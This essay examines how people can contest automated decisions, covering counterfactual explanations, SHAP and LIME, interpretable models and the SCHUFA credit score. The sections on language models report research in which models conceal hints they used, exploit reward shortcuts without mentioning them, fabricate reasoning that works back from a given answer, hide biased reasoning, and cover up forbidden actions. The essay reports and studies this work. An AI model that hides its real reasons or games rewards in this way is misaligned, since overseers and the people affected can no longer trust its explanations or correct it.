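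Models often disagree when an applicant is close to the threshold, or when their estimates differ widely because their training data included few similar people. In the second case, the bank knows little about the applicant, so a human review is more likely to find something new.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this information, because the information lets them understand how uncertain the decision was. The German judgments make that harder to argue. The federal court held that the right of access does not cover how informative a score is or whether the scoring model is scientifically sound. A lawyer could reply that disagreement among models concerns one person's result rather than the model in general, but a claimant could not count on winning that point.

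### Wrong data

Wrong data are the most straightforward ground for a challenge, because the bank can defend its decision only by questioning the correction or its own model. The bank may have recorded someone else's default, an old salary or the same debt twice. The applicant has to prove that the data were wrong and that the correct data would have led to a different decision.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the refused applicant discovers that the default on file belongs to someone else with the same name. If only that error is corrected, the score is 0.2 + 0.4·0·1 + 0.2·0 = 0.2, and the refusal stands. If the salary on file is also out of date and the current one is adequate, correcting both errors raises the score to 0.6, and the bank should approve. An applicant who corrected one error and was still refused might give up without looking for the other.

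Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want lenders to show people the data used about them and give them "what-if access", which would let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. European law already lets people demand a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and Radtke thinks limited access to the decision tool could be one way to give the explanation the GDPR requires.

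### Ignored facts

A model uses only the features its developers chose. Suppose a school's software flags a student's essay as the work of a chatbot, but the student has dated drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The software may have applied its criteria correctly, but a teacher who saw the drafts would drop the accusation. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts like these, which lie outside the model's features and would change the decision if the decision maker considered them.

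They prove that if a lender predicts as well as possible from the information it has, extra information can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds only on average, so a new fact can still lead to a wrong decision in a particular case. The result also assumes that the lender has the extra information about every applicant. Applicants who choose what to send in will include facts that help them, such as a new job, and leave out facts that hurt them, such as gambling debts. A lender that ignored this selection could make worse decisions.

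The model has no input for a signed employment contract, so nobody can calculate how much the contract should add to the score. The applicant has to negotiate with a person and persuade them. The GDPR's right to express one's point of view and the Consumer Credit Directive's right to a review both give applicants a chance to do this, but neither helps much if the reviewer just runs the model again.

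### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, also doubt that one counterfactual is enough to contest a decision, but they think the right ones can help. The disagreement arises partly because Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote want evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to make the bank review it. An error near the applicant's case might meet this lower standard, although if most models have such errors, almost every applicant could demand a review.

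Discrimination is a better argument for counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine that Kenji is turned down for a job. The smallest change that would have got him hired is another year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that the second counterfactual alone entitles him to demand that the employer revoke the decision. He doesn't have to prove that he was the best candidate, because the employer was not allowed to take race into account.

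This does not contradict the theorems, which concern whether a prediction is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints that a decision is based on something it should not be. The second invented bank refuses an applicant with a good income and record who lives in a high-risk district, but would approve the same applicant in a low-risk one. If the law forbids the use of addresses, that counterfactual is enough to show that the refusal was unlawful. If the law allows it, the applicant still has to show that the district stands in for ethnicity or does not predict repayment.

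People usually need different counterfactuals to contest a decision than to do better next time. Recourse tools focus on things people can change, such as savings or work experience. They leave out race, sex and age because people can't change them, but someone contesting a decision often needs to know whether these affected it. An employer who sends Kenji only the advice about experience is giving him accurate information but withholding his best argument against the decision.

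Giving people every relevant counterfactual is not easy either. A model might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination means testing every combination of features like race and gender. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n features, so two features have three and five have 31.

Counterfactuals are also a slow way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because her debts are too high relative to her income. If the explanation happens to include the ratio she needed, she can calculate that hers is already lower, so the bank's figure must be wrong. If it mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error, whereas seeing her file would reveal it immediately.

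In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat or other animal products. The usual reason for this link is that vegan diets contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case means he has to avoid too much iron, so the link does not apply to him. He could tell from the counterfactual that he should bring up his diagnosis, which is the kind of ignored fact that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, but only because he knew a good deal about nutrition and his disease.

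Huang and Grote conclude that people should be able to choose their own counterfactuals and test several. This makes it harder for a company to pick the convenient ones, and it uses what people know about themselves. Queries have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Since most people don't know which questions to ask, Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge, as Vredenburgh had proposed. They leave open how much of this society should pay for.

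Even two well-chosen queries would help the refused applicant at the first bank. A query about the district would show that complaining about the address could not get them the loan. Another, about income and record together, would show that they should ask to see the default and the salary the bank has on file.

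## When a language model decides, do its stated reasons or its inner workings explain the decision?

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with a language model and gives it each application, including a letter from the applicant. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The features are now words, and removing one changes the meaning of the rest. If an explanation method deletes "never" from "I have never missed a payment", it turns a reason for approval into a reason for refusal. Deleting "payment" instead leaves a sentence nobody would write, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it processes real letters. A 200-word letter also has far too many subsets of words for an exact SHAP calculation.

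The bank can also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. This text is in plain language and about this applicant, so the bank could paste it into the refusal letter. But it is another output of the same network and may not match what produced the decision.

### Which words drove the decision?

Typed decision models are a new kind of language model that writes no text. They receive a case and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer. Companies use them to route requests, screen messages and decide which cases a person should see. Because these models give no reasons, word-level importance scores are the obvious way to explain them. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven such models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters.

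Delaunay compared explanation methods on six of the seven models and on an ordinary language model restricted to one-word answers. The test set had 100 texts: 60 pairs of sentences in which people had marked the words that mattered, and 40 artificial emergency-room notes with planted symptoms. The comparison took about 120,000 runs per model.

One SHAP explanation used 512 altered versions of a text. On one consumer graphics card, the explanation took 13 to 54 seconds with the five fastest decision models and 290 seconds with a slower one. An ordinary model that wrote out its reasoning took about 29 seconds per answer on the same task, so 512 answers, one after another, would take about four hours. Word-level SHAP is therefore practical for a model that only returns probabilities, but too slow for routine use on one that reasons at length.

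Delaunay tested faithfulness by deleting the words each method ranked highest and measuring how far the model's probability fell. LIME and SHAP did about equally well, and both clearly beat the simplest method, which removes one word at a time. One of the notes shows why. It describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and mentions that he wears reading glasses and came by ambulance because a relative insisted. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care.

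| Method | Five highest-ranked words |
|---|---|
| One word at a time | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| SHAP | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |

The symptoms in the note support the same prediction, so removing any single word changed the probability by less than 0.01, and tiny fluctuations ranked the mention of glasses third. LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, which leaves some versions of the note with hardly any symptoms.

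The one-word method still scored best on another measure, the share of top-ranked words that came from the sentences with planted symptoms. For one of the smaller models, that share was about 55%, compared with 48% to 52% for LIME and SHAP and about a third for a random ranking. A hospital that chose the method whose answers looked most medical would therefore have picked the least faithful of the three.

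Even the better methods explained the model's decisions only roughly. For the median text in one task, the linear formula behind SHAP accounted for about 3% of the variation in the model's probabilities. SHAP's ranking of words can still be useful when the formula fits this badly, but its scores don't reliably show how much each word contributes.

### Either word, or both

Delaunay put rules in the instructions to create cases with a known right answer. One rule told the model to classify a note as urgent if it contained the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. Other rules required either of two code words, any of three, or both of two. The table shows how many of the top-ranked words were code words in cases where the models followed the rule.

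| Planted rule | One word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 95–100% | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Either of two | 64% | 74% | 97–99% |
| Any of three | 66% | 49% | 97–99% |
| Both of two | 96–97% | 96–97% | 96–97% |

SHAP found the right words under every rule. But it gave the two code words equal credit whether the model needed one or both, so the scores could not distinguish these rules. Telling them apart takes a separate calculation for the pair:

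interaction(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Here v is the model's output when only the listed words are present. In the first invented bank's formula, with the district at 0, income and record give 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The positive sign means the two together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. Another bank accepts either a good income or a guarantor. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the negative sign means one can replace the other.

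Delaunay then had four other models predict how a decision model would classify 55 new notes. The largest was right 80% of the time both with no explanation and with SHAP scores, and 98% of the time with SHAP scores plus the signs of the interactions. On the ten notes that contained only one of two required code words, it went from no correct predictions to ten. A second model also improved a great deal, but the other two hardly improved. The notes were artificial and few, but the result fits the example of the two invented banks with identical SHAP values.

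These scores cover only the words of the note, but the instructions can matter just as much. Asking one decision model a second question in the same request changed 15% of its answers to the first type of question. Listing the permitted answers in a different order changed 10% of another model's answers. An applicant given a score for every word in their letter would not learn that the order of "approve" and "refuse" on the bank's form had affected the outcome.

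### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced its answer. They can arrange this by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

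If 40 answers change when the hint is added, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of those answers would have changed without the hint. Careful studies estimate how many and correct for it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some tests they told the model which answer they thought was right, and in others they gave it worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the hint had suggested, and only one mentioned the hint, while the rest argued for the wrong answer on other grounds.

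Those models had no special training in reasoning. Newer "reasoning models" learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, which might make the text more faithful because the model uses it to work out the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested this with six kinds of hint, including a professor's supposed opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39%. Both rates were lower for hints that a model ought not to use. Unfaithful chains of thought were also longer on average than faithful ones, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

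More training on hard problems raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted shortcut earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

The rate also depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a test of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the misleading hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so no single percentage can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is. A bank's model might report that it had disregarded an irrelevant remark in a letter, but leave out a clue to the applicant's background that it had used.

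### Without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints, which a critic could call artificial. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether applicant A earns more than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B earns more than A. At least one of its arguments then cannot be what settled the answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

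Another approach is to alter the reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or rephrased them, and checked whether the final answer changed. Models could often still reach the correct answer, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes, so their answers did not always depend on the written steps. The same paper cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. That is a fair description. The tests can still prove that a particular text left something out, although a text that passes may also be incomplete.

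The published percentages mostly come from models that are no longer the best available. Newer evidence on current models measures how much of the thinking appears in the text at all, which is slightly different. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings do not establish what share of hints the new models would mention, but they suggest that stated reasons will not become more complete just because models improve, since a model that can solve more problems internally depends less on writing the steps down.

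### One résumé, two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the reasons language models state when deciding whom to interview, a decision employers already use them to make. They took real résumés from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns, so that each résumé appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. If a model recommended interviews at different rates across these versions, qualifications could not explain the difference.

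Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks used four such instructions and got the same result as long as the prompt was simple. When they made the prompt more realistic by adding a description of the company from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the bias came back, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. It consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, in every model they tested. They suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted them.

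Asking models for reasons did not reliably remove racial bias. With Meta's description in the prompt, three commercial models showed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The bias disappeared when they had to write brief reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

The researchers then used keywords and a second language model to search the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black candidates and for female candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but none of the reasoning texts acknowledged this.

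In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. They had the same engineering degree, the same military background and about 20 years in IT. The model listed the military experience and the résumé's format as concerns for both. It concluded that Williams's skills were transferable and made her worth interviewing "despite some format issues", but that the same concerns might keep Baker out of the top tier.

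Each text is a reasonable assessment on its own, and Baker would have no grounds for complaint if he saw only his. A single pair also proves little, because a small change in wording can arbitrarily tip a close decision. The evidence of bias is the gap in interview rates across many résumés. A company could have found this bias without any interpretability tool by swapping the names and counting the interviews, but not by reading the model's reasoning.

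Karvonen and Marks suggest that stated reasoning may be more faithful on difficult problems, where the model needs the written steps, than in résumé screening, where almost any decision is easy to justify afterwards. This is plausible, but in Anthropic's hint experiments the models mentioned hints less often on the harder questions. A hint may let a model skip the steps that would have made its reasoning informative.

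### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model reads, each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Similar activations tend to go with similar content, and researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

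To find the direction for race, they ran the model on artificial texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. The neutral point b lies halfway between the groups:

b = ½ · (r₁·u + r₂·u)

where r₁ and r₂ are the group averages, and r·u measures how far r lies along the direction u. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation v to the neutral point along that direction and leaves everything else as it was:

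v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the first one tracked race, with an average of 3 for one group and 1 for the other, so the neutral point would be 2. Activations of (2.8, 5) and (1.1, 5) would both become (2, 5), and later layers could no longer use the difference between them. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer and at every word.

In four models with public weights, the edit reduced the bias to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé contained no name but listed membership in the alumni network of a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The direction came from texts that had nothing to do with universities, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the university and used it in their decisions. An importance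 score for the word "Howard" could not have shown this, because the university might have affected the decision through its reputation or location instead.

The edit lowered three models' scores on a general knowledge test by about 1 point or less, and the fourth's by 3.7 points. It also had a larger side effect, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it. In the realistic setting, one model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would increase the overall acceptance rate by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed more than the bias.

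The method has two further limits. The researchers checked the stated reasoning of commercial models but edited activations only in open ones, since outsiders cannot access the activations of commercial models. They also had to know which trait to look for, so the method cannot detect a bias that nobody has thought of, such as the one against drivers of red sports cars that Babic and colleagues imagined.

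### How a model adds 36 and 59

Mechanistic interpretability aims to find out what a model computes internally, without deciding in advance what to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Individual units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million components that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how these components influenced one another in producing the answer. They tested such graphs by suppressing or boosting components in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

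When the model calculated 36 + 59, the graph split into two paths. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get around 92. The other handled only the last digits and worked like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining "around 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and it correctly gives 95, but the graph contained no such steps. The explanation is therefore plausible but not faithful. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever means produced the right next word. People also misreport how they reach their judgements, as the shoppers with the nylon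 stockings did.

The same paper traced a case like those in the hint tests. The researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it to do internally, along with an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The model wrote intermediate steps that led to the user's answer. According to the graph, it had started from that answer and worked backwards to find a step that would fit. A hint test could have shown that the hint affected the answer, but the graph also showed how the model had used it.

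The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The substitute network matched the original model's next word only about half the time, so each graph includes corrections that stand for parts of the computation nobody has explained. The graphs also don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, which is a serious gap when the question is which part of a long application mattered. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, and a loan file can run to thousands of words.

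### From complete accounts to useful tools

Two leading teams have since given up full reverse-engineering as their main aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned to solving practical safety problems directly and measuring progress by results. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the company needed explanations sooner because AI systems had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

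Translating internal activity into ordinary language is proving easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model they wanted to explain. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible. If the description left out most of what the activation contained, the second copy could not rebuild it.

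The descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they began to include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer these from context. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method and found cases where the model internally represented a conversation as a test but never mentioned this in its text. They confirmed the findings with other methods. In a separate test, automated investigators with access to these descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

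But the training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy rebuild an activation, not directly for being true or even readable. A description could do this and still give a human reader the wrong idea, so the auditors needed independent confirmation. According to Lindsey, tools of this kind now underlie the monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

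A model can also represent a fact without using it to make a decision. A translated activation might show that the bank's model had inferred an applicant's ethnicity from the letter, but it may have done so only because it represents many facts about whoever is writing. To find out whether ethnicity affected the refusal, someone would have to neutralise the model's representation of it, as Karvonen and Marks did with race, and run the application again.

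## Should decisions about people be left to models simple enough to read?

If the bank went back to its one-line formula, it would not have to search a language model for traces of ethnicity. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read. Her main reason is that a second model built to explain a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and applicants cannot tell whether their own case is one of those.

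This objection does not apply to counterfactuals, but Rudin still considers them insufficient, because people may not know how hard a change is until they try to make it.

Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects many don't know about the omission, which they could see in a published formula.

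Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The effect of such a ban would depend on how often such a model exists.

### Four lines against COMPAS

Her main example is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

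1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ·(number of rules)

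The number λ is the accuracy the developers would give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule must improve accuracy on the training data by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compared such lists with COMPAS on ten test sets. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by almost two points from one test set to another, so the half-point difference means little.

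The comparison shows that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it. On complexity, she cites two other studies of reoffending in which interpretable models did about as well as standard machine learning. Both tools are 66% accurate, so they misjudge about one person in three, which is a reason to use neither in sentencing.

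### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin attributes such ties to limited data, which usually leaves many different models, called the Rashomon set, predicting almost equally well. If these models are varied enough, some are probably close to a simple function, which should then predict nearly as well. This variety means that good models can disagree about the same person, but it also gives developers a chance to choose a readable one.

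A simple model is most likely to match the accuracy of a complex one on tabular data. A column such as "number of prior offences" already means something, and a few such columns may contain most of the useful information. Whether someone is rearrested or defaults on a loan also depends on events that no column records, such as losing a job. This limits the accuracy of every model and makes ties between simple and complex models more common. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a dog.

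Rudin presents this as likely rather than proven, and finding the simple model can be hard, but she has examples. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model that adds up separate contributions. It won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models were no less accurate on FICO's data. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

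These results come from an advocate of simple models and are at least eight years old, so they do not establish how much less accurate a simple model would be than the best black box in 2026. Rudin's view has support in the title of the 2026 paper that tested SHAP against a readable model, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Target leakage means that the inputs reveal the answer. But the neural networks in the pneumonia project predicted better than the readable rules. A bank can measure its own gap in accuracy by training both kinds of model on its records. Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

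### Images and free text

Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images. Her team therefore builds neural networks whose workings are partly visible. During training, such a network selects pieces of the training pictures as prototypes, such as a blue jay's head. It classifies a new picture by adding up how closely its parts resemble the prototypes. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can see which part of the picture the network matched with which prototype, and those matches produce the answer. But the network also learns its own way of measuring resemblance, which people cannot read.

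Free text is even harder for simple models to handle. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) states that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model, and proposes that a language model read the documents and fill in a fixed set of variables. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, would then calculate the result.

At the invented bank, a language model could read an applicant's letter and enter 1 or 0 for income, record and district, and the bank would then apply the old formula to those values. Leonelli calls the step from language to variables the most uncertain part of the design. Even so, a misreading would appear as a wrong 0, which the applicant could spot and correct without understanding the language model. However, the bank would ignore everything in the letter that does not fit one of the three variables.

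### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, made a similar change when it adopted its twelve-criteria score in March 2026. Consumers can now look up their data and score in a free account and see how many points they lose for an event. Huertas lists the points for payment problems in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Someone with no payment problems on file gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled one gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A problem settled two years ago therefore still lowers the score by 112 points. If a problem is unsettled, SCHUFA calculates no score at all.

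Consumers also see the same score as the companies that have switched to the new score. Previously, SCHUFA showed people a general score and sold companies six others for different industries. The industry scores remain available until the end of 2028, and only about a quarter of the companies that used them had switched by March.

It is harder to determine how much accuracy is lost. SCHUFA says that the new score predicts well and that its business customers have confirmed this in tests, but Huertas reports no figure and advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria are enough for them. SCHUFA did report that 83% of people stayed in the same score class, while 9% rose and 8% fell. These figures do not measure accuracy, because a score could leave most people in the same class and still be worse at identifying those who will default. A proper test would calculate both scores from old records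 and check which one better separated the people who later defaulted from those who did not.

Lenders may already be able to do this. According to banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, SCHUFA keeps historical data on millions of consumers and says that business customers use this data to test the current score. Some of these records could provide the best evidence for a transparent score, but data protection law may have required SCHUFA to delete them.

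Lenders' purchases provide indirect evidence. SCHUFA has offered a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and lenders request it about 300 times a week, as Hesse (2026) reported on the news site mobiFlip, citing the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Some large customers can also get data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score.

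IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) defends the banks' wish for more detail, since a bank should not assess a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan. But it criticises SCHUFA for being less open about these extra products. Lenders apparently believe the twelve criteria miss something that matters for mortgages. That is a reason to use different criteria, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret. SCHUFA could publish a points table for mortgages too.

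### Readable but unfair

A score that people can read may still be unfair. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) includes a complaint from a man who had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695 out of 999. None of the criteria that Huertas lists measures savings. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated normal circumstances at his age as risks. Biallo (2026) reports SCHUFA's assurance that age is not a criterion, but young people still lose points because hardly any 22-year-old has the twenty-year-old bank contract that earns full points.

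The rule list for rearrest has worse faults. It predicts arrest for a man of 20 with no prior offences, but not for a woman of 20 with three. If she turns 21 without committing another offence, the prediction changes to arrest. Rudin argues that people can find and debate such faults more easily in a readable model. She is clearly right here, since anyone can find these two by working through the rules by hand.

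Among people who were not arrested again, both the CORELS lists and COMPAS had wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. Reading the list's four rules, which do not mention race, would not reveal this disparity. Researchers found it by counting the wrong predictions.

Another objection is that people will game a published score. Rudin replies that if a score is well designed, people can raise it only by becoming better risks. SCHUFA's score does not fully pass this test. Some consumers told vzbv that they feel pressure to base decisions such as changing providers on the effect on their score. Staying with an expensive bank to keep an old contract does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan. (vzbv's collection of complaints cannot show how common this is.)

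### When the rules get long

A person could read a list of 200 rules and still be unable to explain the decisions it produces. *No silver bullet* argues that people usually cannot find a correct explanation with no unnecessary parts just by looking at a model, even one that researchers call interpretable.

Even the short list has this problem. A reader who follows the rules in order for a 22-year-old man with five prior offences finds that he is not aged 18 to 20, does not have two or three priors, and does have more than three, so the list predicts arrest. But his age is irrelevant, because the list predicts arrest for everyone with more than three priors. A careful reader will notice this in a list of four lines, but in a list of 200, finding the shortest sufficient reason takes software, which can do it efficiently for rule lists and decision trees. That reason is still exact, unlike LIME's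 approximation, because it is derived from the rules themselves.

Rudin has another answer, which is that a long model can still give each person a short reason. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- a short credit history and at least one bad past account
- at least four bad past accounts
- a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts with missed payments

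The full model might have hundreds of such conditions, but meeting one is enough for refusal, so the lender can give that one as the reason. This explains the refusal correctly but may not help the applicant get a loan. An applicant with a short history and four bad accounts meets the first two conditions. If the lender mentions only the first, the applicant might wait years for a longer history and then be refused under the second. To show applicants what they need to change, the lender has to list every condition they meet.

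### What lost accuracy costs

If a readable score is less accurate, the lender will refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who cannot repay. In medicine, a less accurate model can lead to a patient's death. Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and holds that proven reliability is enough to justify using a model.

*Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable methods, illustrates London's point with two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%, or 100 more of every 1,000 patients who are about to have an arrest. The paper first replies that such gaps often exist because developers have not invested enough in the interpretable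 model, but this does not resolve the example, which assumes they have already tried everything. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a stricter view, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) also judges models by patients' health, but argues that the less accurate model is sometimes better for patients. A correct warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. If they acted on 70% of the black box's correct warnings and 90% of the readable model's, the readable model could help more patients even if it gave fewer correct warnings.

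| Model | Arrests it predicts, per 1,000 | Correct warnings doctors act on |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 850 | 595 |
| Readable model | 750 | 675 |

Since 850/750 is about 1.13, the readable model helps more patients if doctors are at least 14% more likely to act on its correct warnings.

Laypeople in the flat-price experiments followed a visible formula no more closely than a black box, but clinicians may behave differently. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some clinicians only wanted a system to point out suspicious areas for them to examine and did not need it to be very accurate. This explains why a doctor might prefer the readable model. To find out whether patients do better with it, a hospital would have to compare how patients fare under each model, because testing the models' accuracy doesn't measure what doctors do with the warnings.

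## Is there a duty to adopt better interpretability tools as they appear?

A hospital that keeps a black-box model because it saves more patients has to explain the model's decisions with the tools available at the time, and those tools change. Neither LIME nor SHAP existed in 2015. By 2026, researchers could translate some of a language model's internal activity into sentences. The question is whether a decision maker may keep using the explanation tool it started with.

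### The argument

The case for a growing duty has two premises:

1. Anyone who uses a model to make a serious decision about a person owes that person the best account of the decision that is reasonably available.
2. The best account reasonably available improves as researchers develop better tools.
3. Therefore, what decision makers owe grows.

People who think that a justification or good test results are enough will reject the first premise. Those who accept it still have to decide what "reasonably available" means. Anyone can download a method published last week, but nobody yet knows whether it works. A lender cannot use a method that reads a model's internal values if the model's supplier keeps those values secret.

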